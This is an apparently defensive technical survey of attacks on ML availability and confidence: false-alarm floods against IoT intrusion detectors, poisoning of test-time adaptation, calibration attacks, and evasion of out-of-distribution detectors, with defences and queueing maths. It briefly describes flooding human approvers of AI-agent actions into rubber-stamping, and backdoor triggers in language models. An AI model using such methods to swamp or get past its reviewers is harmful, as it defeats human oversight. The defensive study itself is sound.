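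The ATLAS entry now also covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Many organisations require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, so an attacker can waste reviewers' time by provoking a stream of minor actions that all need approval. ATLAS mentions only the wasted time, but a reviewer who has approved 200 trivial actions in a morning may also approve a harmful one without reading it.

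ATLAS rates the technique only as "feasible", while it rates many others "demonstrated" or "realized". MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue that matches attacks with countermeasures, doesn't yet list any countermeasures in its entry for the technique, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. D3FEND's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes a related but slower technique, which is an availability attack as defined here despite its name. Attackers can degrade a model's performance until the victim loses confidence in it, spends money trying to fix it and goes back to doing the work by hand.

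### Harmless messages that look like attacks

*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) provides the most detailed test of this idea. FPR is the false-positive rate. Industrial sensors often report their readings through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. Each sensor publishes its readings to a server, which passes them on to subscribers. A neural network examines the traffic and alerts a security team if it detects an attack.

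The attacker in this scenario has taken over at least one authorised device. They know nothing about the detector's design, training data or features, except that it works from captured network traffic. They use the device to send valid messages with ordinary sensor readings, but alter details that don't affect what the messages mean. The server accepts the messages and nothing harmful happens, but the detector raises an alarm. Chung and Mok's allergy attack also turned harmless-looking traffic against a network, but it first had to make the system generate a bad rule, whereas this attack works on a detector that has finished learning.

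Someone who controls a device inside the network could presumably do more damage than sending odd sensor readings. But the false alarms those readings trigger are useful because they keep analysts busy during a real intrusion elsewhere. Ahsan and Liu point out that an attacker with several devices can use different ones for the false alarms and the intrusion, so that nothing obvious links the two.

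The researchers sent 83,016 altered messages between two machines in a laboratory and ran the captured traffic through four published detectors. All four had correctly classified every ordinary message of this type in Edge-IIoTset, the public dataset of industrial traffic that their developers had trained them on.

| Detector | Altered messages flagged as attacks | Average confidence in the false alarms | False alarms with confidence above 90% |
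|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | 98% | 95% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | 65% | 8% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | 95% | 94% |

Three of the detectors had very high confidence in nearly all their mistakes. This is common when a network receives unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to be less confident about them. By one measure, the altered messages were about five times as far from ordinary MQTT messages as real attacks were. The detectors raised false alarms on these messages even though about a fifth of the harmless packets in Edge-IIoTset use MQTT and none of its 14 kinds of attack do. They seem to have learned to recognise a narrow range of MQTT messages and had no good rule for anything outside it.

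The ordinary messages came from the public dataset and the altered ones from the researchers' own network. The paper reports no test of unaltered messages sent over that network, so some of the false alarms may be due to the change of network. However, Ahsan and Liu found that features changed by their alterations strongly influenced the errors, so the alterations probably account for much of the effect. The test covered only unencrypted traffic, and encryption would change the features that the detectors use.

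### Retraining on the false alarms

The obvious response is adversarial training. Ahsan and Liu added altered messages, correctly labelled "harmless", to the training data at 5, 10 or 25 per 100 ordinary MQTT messages. Even 5 per 100 was enough for the detectors to classify this kind of altered message correctly.

But the retrained detectors got worse at telling real attacks apart. With 10 altered messages per 100, DCNNBiLSTM's overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because most of the test data was harmless traffic that it still classified perfectly. The share of port scans it identified correctly fell from 51% to zero, and the share for SQL injection, an attack on databases, fell from 92% to 19%. The share for password attacks rose from 14% to 89%, apparently because the detector had previously mistaken most password attacks for SQL injection and now mistook most SQL injection for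 password attacks.

Most of these errors mistook one type of attack for another. The retrained detector labelled every port scan as a denial-of-service attack, so an alarm would still have sounded. That is much better than missing the attack, but an analyst who prepares for the wrong attack loses time, and an automatic response could take the wrong action.

Of the other detectors, SF-CNN-LSTM developed nearly the same confusions as DCNNBiLSTM, and Hybrid CNN-LSTM, which used only 18 features, fell to about 52% accuracy. CNN-LSTM-GRU was the only detector that retraining didn't damage. It kept its accuracy of 97%, but an attacker could still fool it with a small change. When the researchers varied the messages in a new way, it recognised only 35% of them as harmless.

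### A review queue near its limit

Ahsan and Liu also simulated how the false alarms would affect a security team. The team could investigate 120 alerts an hour and, in the main simulations, received between 115 and 119, so it was already close to capacity. Before the attack, none of the alerts were false. The attack made between 0.8% and 16% of them false, which Ahsan and Liu matched to an attacker with 1% to 20% of the devices. They report that the waiting time for genuine alerts rose from 56.37 to 154.32 seconds over a simulated hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a simulated day.

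These figures are hard to interpret because the paper calls them averages in one place and cumulative totals in another. The daily figures are probably totals, since an average wait of nine hours is hardly possible for a team that is keeping up with its work. If so, the extra 1.92 hours amount to about three seconds for each genuine alert, too little for an analyst to notice. The simulation also held the total number of alerts constant, so each false alert replaced a genuine one, and there is little reason to expect waiting times to change much. A real flood would add alerts, which is far more damaging.

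A standard formula from queueing theory shows how much more. If staff can clear μ alerts an hour and λ arrive, then

average time from arrival to clearance = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at random, that handling times also vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and that the team works through a single queue in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody ever drops an alert, and it gives a long-run average. For a team that can clear 60 alerts an hour, it gives these results:

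| Alerts arriving per hour | Average time to clear an alert | Average number waiting or in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 59 |
| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

An attacker who adds eight alerts an hour to the usual 50 makes the average alert take five times as long to clear. For a team that normally receives 30, the same eight would raise the average only from 2 minutes to about 2.7. The damage depends on the team's spare capacity, which may be very small if a manager has staffed the team for efficiency.

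The formula can overstate the delay. If every alert took exactly one minute, the average at 58 an hour would be about 15 minutes instead of 30. At that rate, the queue also takes days to build up to its long-run average, so a one-hour burst of eight extra alerts would add little delay. Larger floods cause long delays sooner. If 70 alerts an hour arrive during an eight-hour shift, the team ends the shift about 80 behind. Once arrivals return to 50 an hour, it needs roughly another eight hours to catch up.

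Extra staff help more than one might expect, for the same reason that extra alerts hurt. With 58 alerts arriving an hour, raising capacity from 60 to 70 an hour would cut the average time to clear an alert from 30 minutes to 5. But the attacker can usually add alerts more cheaply than the defender can add analysts.

Analysts could not review every flagged message separately. Ahsan and Liu's simulation was based on a site with 50,000 devices, each publishing one message a second. If an attacker controlled 1% of the devices and the detector flagged 80% of their messages, there would be about 400 false alarms a second, or 1.4 million an hour. The time analysts lose therefore depends mostly on how the system turns flagged messages into alerts.

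### Grouping, quotas and ranking

Grouping duplicate alerts can reduce the load. DCNNBiLSTM gave every false alarm the same label, so a system that grouped alerts by label could present them all as a single item. If it also grouped them by device, there would be 500 items, which would take a team that clears 60 an hour more than eight hours.

The attacker can exploit narrow groups by varying the inputs so that each one starts a new group, and broad groups by hiding a real attack among the false alarms. If a group contains 999 harmless messages and one real intrusion, an analyst who opens five at random before dismissing the group has a 0.5% chance of finding the intrusion. The analyst would do better to look for the messages that differ most from the rest, although a careful attacker would make the intrusion resemble the others.

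A quota limits how many alerts any one source can send to the staff. If each device can send at most five an hour and the staff have room for ten more, a single hijacked device can't do much harm. Two devices can use up all the spare capacity, so the quota protects the staff only if the attacker has few sources. On a website where anyone can open an account, an attacker can easily create more.

Quotas also let an attacker silence alarms. The attacker could use up a device's quota with trivial false alarms, then begin the real attack from the same device, whose further alerts would no longer reach anyone. An attacker who can forge a source's identity could use up a legitimate device's quota in the same way. It seems safer to hold excess alerts for later review than to delete them, and to exempt from the quota any kind of alert that the source has not raised before.

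*Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends that AI agents have cumulative limits across a chain of actions and total limits across all the agents in a workflow. It also recommends watching for approval-splitting, in which agents divide a request among several approvals. Total limits stop an attacker from gaining capacity by adding agents, but an attacker who reaches the total limit can block everyone else's legitimate requests, making the system unavailable to them.

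Ranking alerts by urgency protects the most urgent ones. Suppose 10 of the 58 alerts arriving each hour are urgent and staff always take those first. Under the same assumptions as before, an urgent alert is cleared in about 2 minutes on average and the others in about 36. The average for urgent alerts would stay at about 2 minutes even if ordinary alerts arrived faster than the team could handle them.

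This works only if the attacker can't make false alarms look urgent. A system that ranks alerts by the detector's confidence would fail badly against Ahsan and Liu's attack, because three of the four detectors were more than 90% confident in most of their false alarms. If 45 false alarms an hour were ranked with the 10 urgent alerts, the average time for an urgent alert would rise to about 13 minutes, and staff would get to only about 5 of the other 48 alerts each hour. Ranking alerts by what is at stake, such as a safety system or an office printer, gives the attacker less influence, but they can still attack a low-ranked target and use the flood to keep its alerts at the bottom of the queue.

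None of these methods needs a better detector, but each leaves some alerts unread, so the operator should regularly check a random sample of those alerts. Attackers can also fill the same queue by making a cautious model pass its decisions to people.

### Models that adapt to their inputs

A flood does a different kind of damage when the model changes in response to the inputs. A network trained on clear photographs may perform poorly in fog or with a new camera, and developers can't prepare for every condition. Test-time adaptation addresses this by adjusting the network to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. This often makes the network more accurate, but it also lets one user's inputs affect another user's results.

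Many of these methods work through batch normalisation, a step that puts the numbers inside a network on a common scale. For each internal feature *z*, the network computes

*z*′ = γ(*z* − *m*)/*s* + β

where *m* is the feature's mean, *s* is its standard deviation, and γ and β are learned constants. Normally *m* and *s* come from the training data and stay fixed. With test-time adaptation, the network recalculates them from each new batch of inputs. If fog lowers the contrast of every image in the batch, the new values partly correct for it.

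Suppose a batch contains 200 inputs and a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the honest ones. An honest input with a value of 2 stands out. If the attacker supplies 10 inputs with a value of 20, the batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. Ignoring γ and β, the honest input's normalised value falls from 2 to about 0.2, although nobody has altered that input, and later layers may no longer detect the feature. Some methods, such as Tent, also adjust γ and β to make the network's answers more confident, and these changes carry over to later batches.

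*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, in which the attacker repeatedly adjusts a few inputs to increase the network's errors on everyone else's inputs in the same batch. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, versions of standard image collections with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised the error rate on the other images from 10.7% to 28.0%. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%.

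The same method can be used for an integrity attack. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attacker could make the network give one chosen ImageNet-C image a particular wrong label in more than 92% of trials. Ruining everyone's results takes more malicious inputs than changing one result, as with poisoned training data.

Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's current weights and could see the other users' images before choosing the malicious ones, as a dishonest employee might. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that a realistic attacker would have neither kind of access and would have to act while the model is adapting. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, described an attack that requires no knowledge of the weights and no altered inputs. It exploits the fact that a model reinforces its own errors if it keeps learning from inputs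 it has misclassified. They note that ordinary users could cause the same decline in performance by accident.

### Medians, copies and their costs

An operator can limit the attacker's influence by mixing the batch's statistics with the fixed ones from training. Wu and colleagues found that giving the training statistics a weight of 60% didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. When they also relied entirely on training statistics in the last few layers, the success rate of targeted attacks fell by about half, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker could still overcome the defence by increasing the number of malicious inputs.

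*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median. In the earlier example, the 10 malicious inputs would move the batch median by only about 0.07, while they would move the mean by 1. The table gives the error rates on honest images when the network adapts only its normalisation statistics.

| Dataset (malicious share of the batch) | Mean, no attack | Mean, under attack | Median, no attack | Median, under attack |
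|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (20%) | 14.9% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C (20%) | 40.1% | 59.8% | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-C (10%) | 66.6% | 81.5% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the median raises the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points when there is no attack and prevents about half the damage when there is one. It lowers the average error rate if attackers interfere with more than about 3% of batches. On ImageNet-C, it prevents almost all the damage but raises the error rate by 2.9 points without an attack, so attackers would have to interfere with about 20% of batches before it lowered the average. Few operators are likely to face that many attacks, although a single bad batch may matter more than the average error rate in a system that controls machinery.

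The defence is also only partly robust. The median resists a malicious minority, but Park and colleagues' method still calculates the batch's spread from a mean of squared distances. In the earlier example, the spread would still rise to about 4.6, and the honest input's normalised value would fall to about 0.4. They also tried using a median for the spread, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

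Removing suspicious inputs before the model adapts doesn't work well either. Existing filters discard inputs the model is unsure about, but the model tends to be very sure about malicious ones. When Park and colleagues made 20% of a batch malicious, at least 15% of the inputs left after filtering were malicious.

More recent work casts doubt on how well the median protects against an attacker who prepares differently. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that makes the model give a chosen label to any image with a particular trigger, while its other answers look normal. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against the median defence, even though the attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method or the other users' images. The attacker prepared the malicious inputs against an ordinary model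 that uses means, and the resulting shifts carried over to one that uses medians.

A defence that averages the model's weights over time reduced the attack's success to about 13%. The researchers then raised it to about 41% by blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious images. This is an integrity attack, and they didn't test whether the same approach could ruin accuracy for everyone. They argue that indiscriminate damage offers a rational attacker little benefit, but they overlook competitors and extortionists who want the service to fail.

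Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tried a defence called SAFER. It makes four altered copies of each image, for instance by blurring them, and compares the internal features that the network computes for all five versions. It discards the version that agrees least with the others and combines the predictions for the rest. The attacker in their tests prepared altered images on a separate model and couldn't see the real one. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the defence had these effects on the accuracy of Tent:

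| Method | No attack | Half the images altered | All images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent alone | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

These results are weaker evidence of harm to other users than Wu and colleagues' results, because the accuracy figures include the altered images. When the attacker altered half the images, Tent's accuracy was only 3.5 points below the midpoint between its accuracy with none altered and with all altered, so most of the loss probably came from errors on the altered images themselves.

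JPEG compression provides most of SAFER's benefit with much less computation. SAFER processes five versions of every image, which takes roughly five times as much computation whether or not anyone is attacking. A version with two altered copies takes about three times as much and keeps most of the protection. On another dataset, OfficeHome, SAFER lowered accuracy by about 5 points for some kinds of image when there was no attack. Koziak and Guo report that SAFER failed against an attacker who knew about the defence and optimised the images to survive the blurring and other changes.

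Stopping users from sharing an adapted model is a more reliable solution. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to each input separately avoid the risk, because no input can affect another, but usually perform worse than methods that use a whole batch. A company could instead keep each customer's inputs in separate batches and return to the original model afterwards, so malicious inputs would affect only the attacker's results. This would suit a factory that submits thousands of images an hour, but not a public service where most people submit one.

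## Overconfidence and attacks on confidence scores

Many systems act on a prediction only if the model's confidence is high enough. This check fails when a network assigns high confidence to its mistakes, as three of Ahsan and Liu's four intrusion detectors did. High-confidence mistakes are common even without an attacker. An attacker who can manipulate confidence can make such a system useless without changing any of the model's predictions.

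### How a network turns scores into confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score *z* for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top class gets a confidence of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. If every score were five times as large, the exponentials would be about 22,026, 148 and 1, and the network would choose the same class with 99% confidence.

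Ordinary training encourages large scores. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.4 at 67% and 0.007 at 99.3%. Even after a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss by enlarging its scores. This raises its confidence even if its accuracy on new inputs doesn't improve, so its confidence comes to exceed its accuracy.

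Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, is the simplest correction. The developer divides all the scores by a number *T*, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. In the example above, a *T* of 5 would bring 99% back down to 67%. The method doesn't reduce accuracy, because dividing by a positive number never changes which score is highest. But the developer chooses *T* on familiar data, so it may be wrong for unfamiliar data.

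### Near-certainty far from the training data

In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that many networks give nearly 100% confidence on inputs far from the training data. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in one of its classes arbitrarily close to 100%.

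The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Each unit is either on or off, so a finite network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin can cross only so many boundaries, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class *k* is

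*z*ₖ(α*x*) = α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed for that region. For almost every direction, one class has the largest *v*ₖ·*x*, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. If its lead over a single rival were 0.5α − 1, its confidence would be 73% at α = 4, 99.3% at α = 12 and 99.995% at α = 22. Temperature scaling with a fixed *T* only delays this, because the lead divided by *T* still grows without limit.

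The theorem requires that the final layer be linear and feed into softmax, that no two classes have identical weights *v*ₖ in any region, and that the input be free to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't prove that a network will be overconfident about any particular photograph. It applies more directly to measurements with no fixed upper limit, such as the number of bytes in a network connection, unless the developer clips them to a fixed range.

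### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(answer is right | confidence = *q*) = *q*

Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The most common summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compute

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

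where *n*ᵦ of the *N* predictions fall in bin *b*. For example, suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 98%, of which 95% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 55% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.078, so confidence is off by about 8 percentage points on average.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

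### When a 95% threshold stops working

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 10,000 letters into 100 types. If the model's confidence is above 95%, the system acts on the letter automatically; otherwise, an employee reads it. The model classifies 9,000 of the letters correctly. The table compares normal operation with four idealised ways of corrupting the model's confidence.

| Confidence scores | Handled automatically | Wrong among these | Sent to staff |
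|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,000 | 70 | 3,000 |
| All raised above 95% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All lowered below 95% | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| High for wrong answers, low for right ones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Random | about 500 | about 50 | about 9,500 |

The model's accuracy is 90% in every row, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would show nothing unusual. Normally, 99% of the automatic decisions are right. With random scores, only 90% are, which is no better than choosing at random which letters to automate. If the attacker reverses the scores, every automatic decision is wrong. Lowering all the scores is also an attack, because it forces the model to abstain. Moving the threshold helps the insurer only if right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

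Confident mistakes can also drive users away. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo cite user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust in a system and their performance with it.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested all four kinds of corruption on image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to an image while keeping the predicted class *k* the same. To raise confidence, the attacker minimises

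1 − *p*ₖ

and to lower it, the attacker minimises the lead over the closest rival:

*p*ₖ − (the highest probability of any other class)

A "maximum miscalibration" attack raises confidence when the model is wrong and lowers it when the model is right. A "random confidence" attack picks a random target for each image and moves the confidence towards it. Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv described an attack much like maximum miscalibration in 2021.

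In the black-box version, the attacker alters the image, submits it, and keeps the change if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the predicted class stays the same. This requires a system that reports its confidence. The white-box version uses the network's gradients to choose the changes.

For a model with accuracy *q* and *K* classes, the worst possible ECE is 1 − *q*/*K*, or about 0.99 for a model with 88% accuracy on 100 classes. This occurs when every wrong answer has 100% confidence, which contributes 1 − *q*, and every right answer has the lowest possible confidence, 1/*K*, which contributes *q*(1 − 1/*K*).

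The table gives the black-box results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has 88.1% accuracy. ViT, a newer design called a vision transformer, has 93.5%.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: average confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.064 | 88.2% |
| Lower confidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.572 | 40.4% |
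| Raise confidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.043 | 97.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.616 | 43.1% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.549 | 47.1% |

The maximum miscalibration attack fell well short of the 0.99 ceiling. Obadinma and colleagues attributed this to the limited number of attempts they allowed. Their stopping rule probably contributed too, because it ends the attack once the top two classes are almost tied, which can happen when both are near 50%.

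ECE badly understates the harm that raising the confidence does to a system that relies on a threshold. ResNet-50's average confidence was 99.6%, so most of its wrong answers must have passed a 95% threshold. Yet the change looks nearly harmless when measured by ECE, and it even improved ViT's ECE, because ViT had been underconfident.

The attacks also worked on Caltech-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). On GTSRB, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.419 for ResNet-50 and from 0.040 to 0.519 for ViT. Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. On CIFAR-100, lowering ResNet-50's confidence by 10 points from about 90% took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by the same amount took 36.5.

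These figures assume an attacker who alters every image the model receives. Someone who controlled a camera feed could do that, but an ordinary user could corrupt the model's confidence only on their own inputs. Maximum miscalibration also requires the attacker to know the correct label for each image. The attacks are weaker without access to the target model. Images altered to lower ViT's confidence raised ResNet-50's ECE only to between 0.10 and 0.20.

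Calibration attacks were harder to detect than ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense scored 100% against ordinary black-box adversarial examples, 71% against attacks that lowered confidence and 52% against those that raised it. This is probably because an attack that never changes the predicted class leaves fewer traces inside the network.

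Poisoning the training data can have a similar effect. Huimin Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could use it to make a network highly confident about chosen unfamiliar inputs, without changing any of the original labels.

### What protects the confidence scores

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against maximum miscalibration. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

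| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | ECE with no attack | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration before the attack but didn't help against it, because it rescales all the scores with a single *T*, whether or not the attacker has altered them. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine points, nearly doubling the number of errors even when there is no attack.

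Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly changes the model's reported scores to mislead an attacker who searches by trial and error. It preserves accuracy, but it was designed for black-box attacks, so it may offer little protection against someone who has the network's weights. It also worsened ViT's calibration on CIFAR-100 when there was no attack, raising the ECE from 0.064 to 0.106.

Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, moves low confidences into a narrower and higher range. The reasoning is that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so low scores are suspect. The improvement in ECE is large but somewhat misleading. If the method keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, as it seems designed to, wrong answers that ranked above right ones still do, so the insurer's threshold works no better even though the average confidence is closer to the accuracy.

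Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, can also protect confidence scores. It averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an input, so that the average confidence has a provable lower limit for any alteration below a given size. Obadinma and colleagues found in tests that the attacks hardly changed this limit, but they still see a need for other defences because the method is slow and less accurate.

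### The stated confidence of language models

Attackers can corrupt a language model's confidence scores, whether the scores come from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or from a figure it writes, such as "90% sure".

In a 2024 paper, *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Qingcheng Zeng and colleagues planted a trigger in four language models. When a multiple-choice question contained the trigger, the model's probabilities moved towards a pattern that the attacker had chosen, while its top answer stayed the same. The paper reports a 100% success rate with each of three kinds of trigger. The attacker needs to control some of the model's training, so this is mainly a risk for people who use a model from an untrusted supplier.

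In a 2025 study, Obadinma and Zhu attacked the confidence that models state in writing. They reworded questions slightly without changing the meaning, and also added text modelled on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both methods distorted the stated confidence and, unlike the image attacks, often changed the answers too. Common defences mostly failed or made things worse. Both studies tested models that are now a year or more old, so they show that the weakness is real but not how serious it is in current models.

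### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration on familiar data doesn't help much on kinds of input that the training data didn't cover. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those labels to a chest X-ray. Developers can put a detector in front of the classifier to reject such out-of-distribution inputs or pass them to a fallback.

The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced in 2016, rejects an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. It relies on networks being less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which is often true but far from reliable.

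ODIN, from 2017, improves on this in two ways. First, it divides the scores by a very large temperature, such as 1,000. With *K* classes, the highest probability is then approximately

(1/*K*) × (1 + (top score − average score) / *T*)

ODIN's probabilities are all close to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, so they are useless as estimates of accuracy. But they still rank inputs by how far the top score is above the average, whereas ordinary softmax gives most inputs a confidence near 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart. ODIN also changes each input slightly to raise its confidence. This tends to have more effect on familiar inputs, which widens the gap between them and unfamiliar ones.

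Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The developer adds a large collection of unrelated images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when it sees them:

loss = (usual loss on normal examples) + λ × (distance from an even spread on the unrelated ones)

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images. The softmax baseline also accepted 52% of unfamiliar images, compared with 26% for ODIN and 4.5% for outlier exposure. Outlier exposure had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 94.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 75.3% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100. However, it requires a suitable collection of unrelated images, and Chen and colleagues used one with 80 million.

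### Altered outliers get through

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the inputs. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) slightly altered unfamiliar images so that a network would assign them to a chosen class with high confidence. ODIN and another leading detector could catch close to 85% of unaltered outliers but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones. In examples from networks trained on CIFAR-10, the alterations raised average confidence from 53% to about 100%.

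The attacker in most of these tests knew everything about the network, but Sehwag and colleagues also fooled a commercial content-moderation service whose workings they couldn't see. They classify the attack as an integrity attack because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the network gives. It also threatens availability if people rely on the detector to tell them which answers to ignore. A moderation team, for instance, could receive many meaningless images that its filter had confidently labelled as prohibited.

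Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, explained that very different images can have the same internal features because a network discards most of its input. ResNet-18 reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to 512 features before it computes any scores. A layer that adds two pixels together, for example, can't distinguish values of 0.2 and 0.6 from 0.7 and 0.1. Any detector that uses only the features must treat images with the same features alike.

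The researchers found these images by starting with a chest X-ray, a lung scan or random noise and adjusting it until its features matched those of an ordinary photograph. They repeated this for 1,000 photographs, and the average mismatch was usually less than 0.1% of the largest feature. The softmax baseline's AUROC fell to about 64% for the X-ray and 50% for the noise. Liang and colleagues suggest checking whether the original image can be reconstructed from its features. If an X-ray had the features of a photograph of Santa Claus, the reconstruction would look like Santa Claus instead of the X-ray. They didn't test this check, and an attacker who knew about it could try to defeat it.

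### Training the detector on attacks

Altering outliers to look normal is only half the problem. Chen and colleagues also altered normal images so that a detector would reject them, which would take a working service away from its users. Their defence, ALOE, combines outlier exposure with adversarial training on both kinds of alteration:

loss = (worst-case loss on altered normal examples) + λ × (worst-case distance from an even spread on altered outliers)

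"Worst-case" here means after the most harmful change an attack can find within a set limit. In the table's CIFAR-10 results, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. As before, each detector accepts 95% of the normal test images, some of which are altered in the tests under attack.

| Method | Accuracy | Outliers accepted, no attack | Outliers accepted, under attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack |
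|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 94.1% | 52% | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| ODIN | 94.1% | 26% | 93% | 94% | 28% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6% | 4.5% | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| ALOE | 93.9% | 5.5% | 54% | 98% | 91% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 93.9% | 4.5% | 42% | 99% | 93% |

An AUROC of 10% is much worse than guessing. It means that under attack, the detector usually rated altered outliers as more normal than altered normal images. ALOE prevented most of this and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100. Like other adversarial training, it also takes longer than standard training.

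An AUROC of 91% makes ALOE look better than it is. At the threshold in the table, ALOE still accepted more than half of the altered outliers. The attack was also very weak. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by 4 instead of 1, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 76%.

More recent tests use much larger alterations. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) allowed changes of up to 8 and retrained the older methods for comparison. HALO trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and, separately, to keep its output stable when someone alters them. It does the same for outliers, for which the correct output is an even spread across the classes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy partly because it makes the network more cautious than it needs to be, so HALO adds a "helper" term to discourage this.

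These are average AUROCs over six collections of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

| Method | No attack | Normal images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 97% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| ALOE | 77% | 53% | 59% | 36% |
| HALO | 91% | 78% | 80% | 62% |

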